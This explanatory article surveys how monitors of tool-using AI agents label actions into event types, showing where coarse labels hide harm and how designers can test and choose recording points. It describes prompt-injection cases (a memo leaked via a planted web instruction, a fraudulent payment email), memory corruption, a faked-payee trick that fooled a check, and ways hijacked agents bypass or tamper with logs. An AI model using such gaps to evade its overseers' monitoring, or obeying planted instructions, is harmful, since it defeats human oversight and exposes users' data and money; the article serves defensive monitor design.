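# How AI agent monitors sort actions into event types, and which harms the sorting hides

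## Why monitors sort agent actions into types

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading their results and choosing the next call. A monitor is software that observes an agent's actions and flags, blocks or logs them. Agents can act in thousands of ways, such as running shell commands, sending emails, querying databases and editing their own stored notes. Many monitors therefore first label each action with an event type, such as "read", "write" or "network", and then apply their rules and statistical detectors to the labels. The labels and the rules for assigning them make up the monitor's action taxonomy. A small taxonomy lets one rule cover many actions, but it also discards detail that is sometimes the only difference between a harmful action and an ordinary one.

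### From tool call to verdict

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and what has happened so far, then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the arguments to pass to it. The model only produces text, so a program called the agent runtime carries out the call. According to the security survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the runtime parses the model's output, checks the types of the arguments and sends the request to a local program or a remote service. The runtime then returns the result to the model, which makes another call or stops.

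The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that appeared in late 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call tools. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), an MCP server advertises a set of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, and the AI assistant chooses which to call. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) counts more than 14,000 public GitHub repositories tagged as MCP servers. The protocol is still changing; *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) cites a revision dated 28 July 2026. MCP fixes the form of a call, but whoever writes the server chooses the names and arguments, so two servers can offer the same operation under different names. Many actions bypass MCP. *CAVA* (2026), a proposal for checking agent actions at runtime, lists shell hooks, API gateways, browser automation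 and workflow engines among the other routes.

Normalisation converts the records from all these routes into a common format. Mishra and Sharad (2026) give an example in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. A user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales and write a memo. The agent reads a spreadsheet, searches the customer database, writes the memo and shares it to a restricted channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. In raw form, the last action is a call to a Slack operation named chat.postMessage, with the channel and the text of the message as arguments. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts the call and emits a short structured record. The record holds the time, the user, the agent, an identifier for the authority under which the agent is acting, the tool, the operation, the outcome, an identifier for the message, the name of the channel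 and the normalised action, "share", but not the text of the message.

The gateway assigns the type "share" by a fixed rule based on the operation's name, the kind of endpoint and the kind of resource. Mishra and Sharad require only four verbs (read, write, share and invoke) and call this first tier "intentionally coarse", though a deployment may add others such as delete. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which checks agents against European data-protection law, instead uses six event kinds: user message, assistant message, tool call, tool return, consent and erasure. In that scheme all tool calls have the same type, and annotations for the categories of data and the purposes involved distinguish them.

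*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes how a framework named AgenticRV turns a normalised record into a decision. For each monitor, a projection function keeps only the fields of the event that the monitor's configuration selects. An abstraction function then converts those fields into the kind of input the monitor accepts, perhaps a few true-or-false statements. If π is the projection and α the abstraction, the monitor's observation of an event e is α(π(e)), so a field that either function drops cannot affect the verdict. The framework translates the monitor's verdict into a common vocabulary (permit, reject, inconclusive, error), and a policy then selects a reaction, such as allowing or blocking the call. For the Slack message, a monitor that checks for approval could work from the verb and an approval flag, while one that checks destinations needs the channel's name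 or at least a reliable label for it.

Detail can disappear at any point along this path. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) separates the event in the world, the record that captures it, the observation that normalises one or more records, and the finding that compares the evidence with what should have happened. This helps diagnose missing detail, because a field that is in the record but not in the projection is a configuration problem, while a field that nobody recorded is lost.

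### The case for coarse types

The most practical argument for coarse types is that one rule can cover many platforms. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that applies a single safety policy to a mixed fleet of agents. An agent may type an entry into an on-screen calendar, call the calendar's API directly, or issue a model-generated tool call. The system converts all three into events with the same structure, so one policy governs them. Security teams already work this way with conventional logs. Microsoft says normalised rules in its Sentinel product detect password guessing, or logins from two places too far apart for the user to have travelled between them, across Okta, AWS and Azure. The rules also cover sources that a customer adds later. For agents, covering new sources may matter more than covering many platforms, because a rule that lists tools by name misses any tool added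 after the rule was written.

A rule that ignores product names could in principle also catch unsanctioned agents on company computers, even those missing from every catalogue. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) evaluates such a rule. It flags any language interpreter or similar runtime that has an outbound encrypted web connection open (port 443) and has also started a command shell, directly or through another process.

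Mishra and Sharad counted the query steps an analyst needs to find a sequence that looks like data theft. Ordinary logs require between 8 and 14 steps to join sources, translate each tool's vocabulary, reconcile identities and guess at time windows. Their common format requires two or three, though part of that reduction comes from the shared authority identifier rather than from the verbs. Queries ran at about the same speed either way, so the benefit is in writing and maintaining them.

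Statistical detectors also need coarse types because they learn from repetition. Raw tool calls hardly ever repeat exactly, since file paths, search terms and message texts differ. Even tool names can be too specific. ATBench, one of the datasets Zavrak uses, contains 1,000 agent sessions and 2,084 different tools, so there are more tools than sessions from which to learn their normal use. Four verbs allow 64 possible sequences of three actions, while 2,084 tool names allow about nine billion. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes the extreme case for ordinary programs, in which every possible sequence occurs in normal use and so none can count as an anomaly.

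Monitors also sort actions into types to limit storage costs and review time. In Mishra and Sharad's test deployment, the normalised record took 588 bytes, up from 341 for a plain log entry. Their synthetic workload, which they chose as a stress test, ranges from four million to a billion events a day. A billion normalised records would fill roughly 590 gigabytes, even without email bodies or attachments. Reviewers can also scan a column of verbs and destinations far faster than the memos and query results behind them.

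The last reason is privacy. Arguments and results contain whatever the agent is working on, which may be personnel files, customer correspondence or passwords. A monitor that keeps them creates a second copy of this material, which the organisation must also protect. Mishra and Sharad's gateway works without prompts or the contents of calls, and each organisation can decide whether to store content separately.

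These are strong reasons to use a common vocabulary for rules and statistics, and a monitor with no event types would be hard to run at any scale. But they do not show that four verbs are enough to detect any particular harm.

### A pair of actions with the same type

Suppose the agent that wrote the sales memo adds a reader to the document in two separate sessions. In the first, it gives routine access to a colleague in finance. In the second, it leaks the document to a stranger's private address, which it took from instructions planted in a web page. Mishra and Sharad's mapping turns the operations addMember, setPermission and createLink into "share", so both sessions produce a successful "share" by the same agent with the same tool.

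Their format does have two optional fields that would tell the two actions apart. One gives the direction of the action (internal, external or unknown), and the other identifies the recipient. If the deployment leaves them empty, the two actions form an overlapping pair, meaning that the detector can't distinguish them and must treat them alike.

Filling in the direction solves this case but not the general problem. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of attacks on tool-using agents, notes that an external email is no attack when the user's own task called for it. Its grading method therefore also checks the action's arguments, such as whether the recipient matches the attacker's address or the file matches the attacker's target. That works in a test where the attacker's goal is recorded. A deployed monitor has no such record, and the label "share, external" applies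 both to an invoice sent to a client and to a memo sent to a thief.

### Earlier monitors that left out detail

Computer security has made this trade-off before. In the 1990s, Forrest and colleagues built a detector for Unix programs that used system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, read from it and so on. The detector used the order of the calls but ignored their arguments, so opening a mail queue and opening a password file both counted as "open".

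The method slides a window along a trace of normal behaviour and records which system calls follow which, up to k positions later. Each pair in a new trace that is missing from the record counts as one mismatch. In the worked example, with k = 3 and a normal trace of eight calls, changing one call produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%. The maximum number of mismatches for a trace of length L is k(L − (k + 1)/2). For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages generated more than 1.5 million system calls, which reduced to a database of about 1,500 entries. Traces from other common programs differed clearly from this database.

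They acknowledged that some intrusions might show up only in aspects of a program's behaviour that they had left out. In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) later explained that they had wanted a method light enough to watch every running program in real time and general enough to need no special knowledge of any of them. They had planned to start simply and expand if necessary.

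Attackers learned to make harmful sequences of system calls resemble normal ones. *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* (Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, 2003) attributed this weakness to models that did not use all the available features of a call, and added the call's arguments. It reported better detection and precision than earlier approaches, with minimal overhead. *Anomalous System Call Detection* (Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, 2006) describes a model that learns the usual length of a text argument and bounds the probability of anything longer by σ²/(l − μ)², where μ is the average length, σ² the variance and l the length of the new argument. With an average of 40 characters and a variance of 100, an argument of 240 characters gets a bound of 0.0025 and looks suspicious.

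The newer detector examined each call in isolation, so it ignored the sequences that Forrest and colleagues had relied on. It also depended on attacks having unusual arguments, and Mutz and colleagues state that it would miss an attack whose values were indistinguishable from ordinary use. Such a detector may well miss an agent emailing a document to the wrong person, since a stranger's address is about as long as a colleague's and made of the same characters.

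Network monitoring took a similar course for a different reason. Sperotto, Schaffrath and colleagues note in *An Overview of IP Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* that inspecting the contents of every packet is difficult on fast links. Operators therefore turned to flow records, which summarise groups of related packets by properties such as addresses, port numbers and byte counts. Hofstede, Čeleda and colleagues estimate in *Flow Monitoring Explained* that flow records take up around 1/2000 of the volume of the original traffic, which would reduce a day's 2.1 terabytes of campus traffic to about one gigabyte. Flow records were also traditionally less intrusive because they drew only on packet headers, but that advantage is fading as vendors and standards bodies add application data to them.

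Zavrak makes the comparison with agents directly and finds that it does not hold. Attacks on tool-calling agents mostly change the content of calls without changing their outward pattern, so a summary like a flow record omits what changed.

### How to read a detector's results

Two rates describe how a detector behaves at a given alarm threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Neither tells a reviewer how many alerts will turn out to be real. For that one needs precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. If the base rate is b, then

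precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)),

where TPR and FPR are the two rates above.

The table shows how a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would perform on two mixes of sessions. The first is an imagined deployment in which one session in a thousand is harmful. The second is RAS-Eval, the main dataset in Zavrak's study, where attacked sessions far outnumber benign ones.

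| | Imagined deployment | RAS-Eval mix |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 4,402 |
| Harmful sessions | 10 | 3,797 |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 9 | about 3,417 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | about 100 | about 6 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 99.8% |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the deployment, a reviewer would open about eleven false alarms for every real one, and could not have predicted this from the detector's precision on the benchmark.

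Researchers often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) because it depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. On RAS-Eval, Zavrak's detectors reached about 0.64 when they had only tool names, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of the response, and more than 0.89 with the text itself. But AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would raise far too many false alarms for any team to review, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have the 8% precision of the imagined deployment.

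## Testing whether a set of event types hides a harmful action

A detector can perform badly because its scoring rule is poor or because its input lacks the detail that makes an action harmful. More training may improve the rule, but it can't restore missing detail. A designer can look for missing detail before building the detector by comparing the records that harmful and legitimate actions produce.

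### Why an overlapping pair gets one score

Let the projection π(x) now stand for everything a given detector receives about an action x, after every step that can drop detail, from the first recording to the final conversion into the detector's input. In this notation, a harmful action a and a legitimate action l form an overlapping pair if

π(a) = π(l).

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) formulated this condition in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* for attacks on an agent's self-state, meaning the stored memory, instructions and configuration that shape its later behaviour. An agent must update some of its self-state files during normal work, so an attacker who has taken control of the agent can corrupt a file through the same account and the same operation as a legitimate update.

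A detector that receives only π(x) must treat the two actions alike, for the following reason:

1. The detector computes its score from π(x) and nothing else, so the score is s(x) = g(π(x)) for some function g.
2. The actions overlap, so π(a) = π(l).
3. A function gives the same output for the same input, so g(π(a)) = g(π(l)), and therefore s(a) = s(l).
4. Any alarm threshold lies either above that shared score, in which case the detector flags neither action, or at or below it, in which case it flags both.

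The argument holds for every g, so a larger model or a vote among several detectors makes no difference if they all work from the same input. A detector that makes random choices may flag a and pass l, but it is just as likely to do the reverse, so its AUROC over many such pairs is 0.5. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) measured this with pairs of agent tasks that differ in one fact, which decides whether an action is authorised. Before that fact appears, the two versions are identical, and the measured AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51.

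Supplying the missing fact makes it possible to tell the two actions in a pair apart, but the detector still has to use it. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) built 123 pairs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Within each pair, the tool call and the text of the instruction were byte-for-byte identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, which has no authority to give orders. Without the source, the two members look the same, so the score for ranking the unauthorised one higher has to be 0.5. With the source shown, a judge model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.967, one with 3 billion scored only 0.561, and one with half a billion stayed at 0.5.

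Whether a harmful action overlaps with a legitimate one depends on the detector's input. Another program on the same computer could read the contents of the file and tell an attack on self-state from a legitimate update. Chen and colleagues also do not claim that every such attack overlaps with a legitimate update.

### The sufficiency test

A policy divides actions into allowed and forbidden ones. A set of event types is sufficient for that policy only if no type contains both. If a type contains both, any detector that receives only the type gets the same input for an allowed action of that type as for a forbidden one, so the two actions form an overlapping pair. When every type contains only allowed or only forbidden actions, a lookup table that gives a verdict for each type enforces the policy without error, provided the monitor assigns the types correctly.

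Ferrando proves more generally that an exact monitor exists if and only if cases that produce the same observation always have the same correct answer. This condition is necessary by the argument about scores above. It is also sufficient, because a monitor can respond to each observation with the correct answer for any case that produces it. All such cases have the same correct answer, so the choice of case doesn't matter.

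The test covers only what can happen in the deployment. If an agent cannot send anything outside the company, the type "share" is sufficient for a rule against external sharing, because every "share" is internal. Connecting the agent to a new email server can make the type insufficient, even if the monitor stays the same.

The same records can also be enough to enforce one policy but not another. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) considers an agent hired to probe a client's websites for weaknesses. The agent may send only GET and HEAD requests, which normally just fetch information, and only to subdomains of example.com. The monitor sorts events into three classes (network, file system and program execution) and records details such as the target and request method. These details are enough to enforce the rule, so the monitor can block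 a request to an attacker's server whatever led the agent to make it. But the records omit the bytes transmitted. A run that hides a password in a request to a permitted site can therefore produce the same events as a run that doesn't, so the monitor can't use these records to enforce a rule against such leaks.

The test can also show which details a monitor can leave out. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) gives a method for finding the coarsest permitted set of labels that still answers a chosen list of questions. In its example, a passport application, either of two checks can establish that a photograph is usable. If usability is the only question, the system may record both checks as "checked". If a later step relies on one checker's certificate, the system needs a separate label for each check. In both cases, it must label unchecked photographs differently from checked ones.

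A designer could respond to a mixed type by blocking every action in it. Ferrando points out that this avoids some unsafe actions but also rejects safe ones, and that the monitor still can't tell them apart. The self-state experiment had the same problem: the controls that stopped every tested way of altering a memory file also stopped an approved update.

### When earlier events separate a pair

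Many actions are harmful only because of what came before them, so the test has to cover histories as well as single actions. The projection of a history is the ordered list of its events' projections, leaving out discarded events. The records are sufficient if no two possible histories have the same projection but different correct verdicts. Earlier events can then distinguish two identical final actions, but only if the monitor recorded a difference between their histories and can connect it to the final action.

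*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads an outside vendor's document containing a planted instruction, reads a confidential internal file, and then tries to email an external recipient. The same email call would be harmless if the message depended only on a public document. The paper's system, FORGE, records which earlier events may have influenced each later one. It marks an event as tainted if the event depends, directly or through other events, on untrusted input, and it traces confidential data in the same way. A single rule blocks any external email that carries both marks. The rule works because the log identifies the vendor's document as untrusted and the internal file as confidential. A log that recorded only "read, read, share" would look the same if both files had been public.

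Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found two banking runs that a monitor can't tell apart from the complete sequence of tool names alone. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to a past business partner's account, which the lookup returned. In the attack, an email tells the agent to "pay the March difference", and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email. To tell the runs apart, the monitor has to compare the payee with the results of the earlier lookup.

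History also doesn't help if the monitor drops the identifiers that link events. Ferrando tested a rule that an agent may send a report on an incident only after someone has approved that incident. With incident identifiers in the log, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and released both safe ones. Without them, an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked the same as an approval and a report that were both for incident A, and the monitors released one unsafe report.

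Discarding events that seem irrelevant can also change a verdict. Another rule in the same system requires an approval within the last six recorded steps before the agent applies a fix. An approval from seven steps earlier is out of date. But if the monitor stops recording one diagnostic step between the approval and the fix, the approval counts as only six steps old and the fix goes ahead. A designer who filters the log to save space therefore has to run the test again.

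Attacked and clean runs sometimes have overlapping histories. An agent may read a web page and then update its memory whether or not the page contains a planted instruction. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same chains of reads and writes in both kinds of run, so a longer log of the same kind would not have helped tell them apart.

### The same problem in control theory and security

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents, when controlling discrete-event systems. These systems change in separate steps, such as a machine starting or a vehicle entering a section of track. A supervisor observes some of the events and can disable some of them. In *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013) use a projection P that erases the events the supervisor can't observe. They call two sequences of events s and s′ "lookalike"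 if P(s) = P(s′).

The main requirement in that theory is observability: if two lookalike sequences are both permitted, any event permitted after one must also be permitted after the other, wherever it can occur there. A further condition deals with which sequences count as completed tasks. The policy must also be controllable, meaning that it never depends on stopping an event the supervisor cannot stop. A suitable supervisor exists if and only if the policy is both observable and controllable.

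A stricter requirement, normality, demands that no possible forbidden sequence be a lookalike of a permitted one. *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) credits it to Lin and Wonham in 1988. If K is the set of permitted sequences and L the set of possible ones, the condition is

K = P⁻¹(P(K)) ∩ L,

where P⁻¹(P(K)) contains every sequence that is a lookalike of something in K. For a policy with yes-or-no answers, this is the sufficiency test for histories.

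The two requirements differ in practice because preventing an action can take less information than detecting it. For example, a monitor might have no record of file deletions but control the agent's permission to delete. If the policy forbids deletions after a failed backup, the monitor can withdraw the permission as soon as it records the failure, even though its log would never show whether a forbidden deletion had taken place. This policy satisfies observability but not normality. According to *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2023), the two requirements coincide when the supervisor can observe every event it can disable. That result applies to projections that keep or erase whole events, whereas an agent monitor often keeps an event but merges it with others under one label.

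A monitor can't enforce some rules, no matter how many fields its events include. Ray credits Schneider (2000) with the result that a monitor that watches a program and steps in before a violation can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps and can't be repaired afterwards. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because at any moment the confirmation might still arrive. Adding a deadline would at least let a monitor detect a missing confirmation. According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), monitors also generally can't enforce rules that depend on comparing several runs, such as noninterference, which requires that secret data have no influence on what outsiders can observe.

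David and colleagues combine the two lines of work. They call a policy enforceable if a monitor can stop every violation without altering any compliant run. Under assumptions that must be proved for each monitor, a policy is enforceable exactly when the monitor's observations distinguish compliant runs from violations and every violation shows up after finitely many steps. So it makes sense to check whether a monitor could enforce the policy at all before adding fields to a log.

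### Four ways a taxonomy fails

Detectors that miss attacks or raise too many alarms can have four faults in their event types, each needing its own repair. Kekatos and colleagues provide real cases of all four. They replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor with five classes of risky action: destructive actions, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The monitor raises an alarm for any action in these classes unless it has recorded an earlier approval.

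A set of event types can hide a harmful action by recording no event for it. In one run, the agent searched a database, read a record, asked for confirmation and deleted the record. The monitor turned these four calls into two events, an approval and a destructive action, because read-only calls produce no event. Those two events are enough to check that the approval came before the deletion, but not to enforce a rule against reading confidential records. A run in which the agent only read a confidential record would produce the same log as one in which it did nothing. Fixing this requires recording more, possibly at a different point in the system, because a tool that bypasses the monitor produces no event under any set of event types.

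A missing event can also cause false alarms. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces rules on the skills of AI agents, treats its recorded facts as complete, so an unrecorded event counts as one that didn't happen. In Ferrando's experiment, a monitor that received only MCP events had no record of approvals given elsewhere, and it blocked both legitimate reports.

**One event type can cover both harmful and harmless actions.** The class "sending data out", like the type "share", includes both emails that the user requested and emails that serve an attacker. A new field can separate them if it records something that differs between the two.

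A monitor can judge a harmless action harmful even when the record contains enough detail, because it assigns the wrong type or applies the wrong rule. Kekatos and colleagues used keyword rules to classify tools, and their first version labelled some read-only lookups as financial actions. It also mistook some harmless calls for approvals, which can suppress an alarm. Correcting the keywords raised detection of successful AgentDojo attacks from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of benign runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. The correction could not remove the false alarms on ordinary emails and payments, because those share a type with attacks.

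**An action in a leftover type.** STAC is a collection of attacks, each a chain of individually harmless calls. Of 483 recorded attacks in STAC, 136 ended in an action outside the five classes, such as editing spam rules, changing calendars or appending text to existing files. If a monitor logs such actions as "other" and keeps the original tool names, a designer can later define new types and apply them to the old logs. Until then, any rule about "other" covers a mixture of unrelated actions. A growing share of "other" events is a sign that the agent has gained tools the taxonomy doesn't cover.

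Whether false alarms or missed attacks are the bigger problem depends on the agent's work. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five classes flagged 79.2% of benign runs because ordinary banking involves moving money. In its travel tasks, they flagged few benign runs but caught only 16.5% of successful attacks.

### A worked example with 10,000 actions

The following numbers are invented. A monitor sorts 10,000 actions into four event types, and 40 of the actions are harmful.

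| Event type | Actions | Harmful | Precision if the monitor flags the whole type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% |
| Write | 2,500 | 20 | 0.8% |
| Execute | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Network | 500 | 3 | 0.6% |
| All types | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |

Every type contains both harmful and harmless actions, so all four fail the sufficiency test. A detector that receives just the type can only choose which types to flag. The most precise choice is to flag every write, which catches 20 harmful actions and raises 2,480 false alarms, a precision of 0.8%. No statistical method applied to the same four labels can be more precise.

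Now the designer adds one field, which records whether a write falls inside the agent's project folder. Of the 2,500 writes, 2,470 are inside the folder, 2 of them harmful, and 30 are outside, 18 of them harmful. Flagging only the 30 outside writes catches 18 harmful actions with 12 false alarms, a precision of 60%. Compared with flagging every write, the monitor misses two more harmful actions but raises 2,468 fewer false alarms.

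The new types still fail the test because both kinds of write include harmful and harmless actions. The field also doesn't help separate the 20 harmful reads, executions and network calls from harmless ones. The test is strict. Passing it means that perfect decisions are possible, but a taxonomy that fails may still be good enough to use. Its usefulness then depends on how unevenly the harmful actions are spread across the types.

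AUROC makes the improvement look smaller. If the monitor ranks event types by their share of harmful actions, AUROC rises from about 0.66 to 0.81, while precision rises 75-fold.

If the designer had instead recorded whether each write happened in an odd or an even minute, each group would probably have held about 1,250 writes, including about 10 harmful ones, and precision would have stayed at 0.8%. For any given information and any tolerated rate of missed violations, there is a lowest possible rate of wrongly blocked actions. Ray proves that finer information never raises this minimum, and lowers it only if it helps distinguish violations from permitted actions.

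### Comparing each forbidden action with its nearest legitimate twin

To find a useful field, a designer can list the forbidden actions and compare the record of each with the record of the most similar legitimate action. The designer can then add the field that is easiest to record among those that distinguish the two.

The list should describe specific actions. "Data theft" is too vague to compare with anything, but "the agent shares the sales memo with an address supplied by a web page" describes a call that someone can run in a test environment.

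The twin should match the forbidden action in everything except the fact that makes it wrong. Two recent benchmarks use this design. In *SEAM* (2026), each harmful task has a benign twin with the same workflow and one changed fact, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. Fayyazi and colleagues change a line in a policy, a message from an owner or the status of a ticket. These are also good changes for a designer to try. For the stolen memo, sharing it with the colleague in finance is too easy a twin, because the direction field already distinguishes that from the theft. A closer twin is sharing the memo with an outside accountant at the user's request.

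The designer then runs both actions through the monitor and compares the records the detector receives, not the raw logs. The records are rarely identical, because times and message identifiers nearly always differ. These differences count only if they would recur in the same direction across many similar pairs. In the memo example, both records contain "share, external", and the remaining differences are noise.

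A yes-or-no field recording whether the recipient's address appeared in the user's request would separate them. It takes almost no space and reveals little about the memo. Ferrando similarly argues that a monitor doesn't need the credential behind an approval if a trusted component has checked it and passes on the result. But a small field can take time to compute. In his benchmark with a 256-kibibyte payload, giving the monitor the whole payload took about 246 microseconds longer than skipping the event, while computing a hash (a short fingerprint of the payload) took about 751 longer.

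The designer should also check whether an attacker could fake the field. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues added a check for whether the payee had appeared in earlier account data. This cut the share of benign runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. When they planted a line that presented the attacker's account as a known contact, 94% of the runs that the check had flagged passed as safe. They stopped this attack completely by accepting only values returned by a lookup that the agent itself had made. The two versions of the check gave the same results on runs without the planted line, so the comparison should include at least one pair in which the attacker tries to fake the field.

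After each change, the designer repeats the comparison for every pair on the list, because one new field may separate several pairs and a new filter may merge actions that used to be distinct. If no practical field separates a pair, the organisation must choose between blocking both actions, sending both to a person for review, and accepting that the harmful one will sometimes get through.

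## Choosing where to record actions

The fields a monitor can use depend on where the designer records the agent's actions. The designer can record them inside the agent program, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system. Records from inside the program hold the most detail about an action's purpose but are the easiest to falsify, while operating-system records hold almost nothing about purpose but are the hardest to falsify.

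### One file read in three records

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) shows what each recording point captures when an agent opens a file, for example by calling a tool named read_file on /data/r.txt. A monitor inside the agent program can record the tool's name, the path and the turn of the conversation in which the agent made the call. A gateway, which the request passes through on its way to the tool, can record the tool's name, the path and the transport headers. The operating system's kernel, which handles every program's requests for files and network connections, can record that a process opened /data/r.txt and which other process started it, but not the tool's name or the session.

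The three points also differ in which actions they cover. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. For example, an agent may call a remote tool server, start a local program, open its own network connection, leave a process running in the background or hand a job to a scheduler. The table combines their counts with the trust properties from *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agent actions.

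| | Inside the agent program | Gateway | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Tool calls that the program dispatches | Tool calls routed through the gateway | Processes started, files opened, connections made |
| Paths covered, out of 15 | 5 | 1 to 3 | Up to 13 |
| Most useful fields | User's request, conversation, arguments, results | Arguments, results | File paths, network addresses, process ancestry |
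| Main gaps | Actions that bypass the program's tool dispatcher | Local commands, direct connections, the user's request | Task, tool, session, encrypted content |
| Who could falsify the record | Code that runs inside the program or can change it | Whoever controls the gateway, or a tool server that misreports a result | Someone who has taken over the kernel |

The counts come from analysing the designs and leave out paths whose coverage depends on how an organisation has set up its system. Toyoda and colleagues tested four of the 15 paths in real runs.

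### Inside the agent program

Many agent programs offer hooks, which let other software run at fixed moments, such as just before or after a tool call. *GENESIS* (2026), which describes a system of agents for building and testing mobile networks, reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code offers 29 hook events. *GENESIS* uses five of them: the user submits a prompt, a tool call is about to run, a tool call has finished, the program issues a notification, and the agent stops. Agent programs offer different events, so a monitor written for one may need changes to work with another.

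A record made at these moments can be very detailed. The conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software telemetry, include fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result, and for the developer's instructions to the model. In the case of the stolen sales memo, a monitor at this point could have the user's request, the web page with the planted instruction and the recipient's address. It could then check whether the address came from the user, which monitors at the other two recording points generally can't do without help.

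The monitor records only what passes through the code it is attached to. Errico notes that it misses tools called through other code and tools that developers added after attaching the monitor. When a call starts a background process, the monitor records the call but not what the process does after the call returns.

*GENESIS* and Errico disagree about how far to trust these records. *GENESIS* describes hooks as an objective witness, because they run as ordinary commands that the model doesn't control. Errico treats the whole agent framework as untrusted, because bugs, bad configuration or malicious code could call a tool without passing through the monitor. Both have a point. A model can't skip a hook merely by writing different text, but many agents can run commands and edit files, often including their own configuration, under the same user account as the agent program. File permissions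 then determine whether a hijacked agent can tamper with the record, so a designer should check them before relying on the log as evidence. The safest arrangement is to send each record immediately to storage that the agent's account cannot change.

### At a gateway

A gateway runs as a separate program, often on a separate machine. Installing one usually requires changing only the address where the agent sends its calls. A hijacked agent has no access to the gateway's log, so it can't erase a call after making it. But the agent still supplies the arguments and the tool server supplies the reply, so if a server returns "success" for something it never did, the gateway records a success.

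According to Errico, a gateway doesn't receive web requests that bypass the tool protocol, direct database connections, local file access, or shell commands. The gateway also lacks the user's original request unless the agent program passes it on. For the sales memo, the gateway's record would include the recipient's address but might hold nothing to compare it with. Errico recommends sending the user's request to the gateway at the start of each session. The request then comes from a component that is untrusted under Errico's specification, so an independent source, such as the application where the user typed it, would be better.

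A company can narrow these gaps by blocking what the gateway can't record. Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions through a gateway from Microsoft's agent governance toolkit. When they added a network rule that blocked all outgoing connections except approved ones, the two actions that tried to connect directly failed, and kernel records confirmed this. Mishra and Sharad point out that a missing record shows that no call took place only when every call in a declared area has to go through the gateway. If routing is optional, the designer has to treat the uncovered channels as unknown.

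Combining the gateway with a second monitor inside the agent program didn't help with actions outside the tool channel. Together, the two checked all seven tool calls in the set, but the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened connections and read credentials, took effect without either one evaluating them. The second monitor added more fields for the same calls.

Organisations whose agent runs entirely on a vendor's servers can install none of this and depend on the vendor to offer a hook. Errico's specification requires the hook to run before the tool acts and to wait for the customer's decision, since a notice that arrives afterwards can't prevent the action. It calls for vendors to report at least the tool, operation, arguments, user and session.

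### In the operating system

Programs must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. A monitor in the kernel therefore records these actions even if the agent program never reports them. On Linux, such monitors often use eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. An attacker can avoid being recorded only by compromising the kernel or acting from outside the monitored machine, so the kernel has the lowest risk of bypass among the recording points Errico compares.

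Amazon GuardDuty is a threat-detection service for Amazon's cloud, AWS. AWS's *Collected runtime event types that GuardDuty uses* lists events for starting a process, looking up a domain name, connecting to an address, opening or renaming a file, changing a file's permissions and about a dozen other operations. A process event can include the program's path, a hash of its file, the user, the parent process and the command-line arguments, which AWS warns may contain sensitive data. An event for opening a file gives the path and whether the program asked to read, write or both, but not the text it read or wrote.

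If the agent shares the sales memo through Slack, GuardDuty's event types would cover a domain lookup and a connection to one of Slack's addresses, but they have no field for the channel, the recipient or the memo. Sharing the memo with a colleague and leaking it to a stranger would produce the same kinds of events with the same destination. Who can read the memo changes on Slack's computers, so no monitor on the agent's machine could record that change directly. GuardDuty also shows customers only the findings it derives from these events, so a customer can't run the pair comparison on the raw records.

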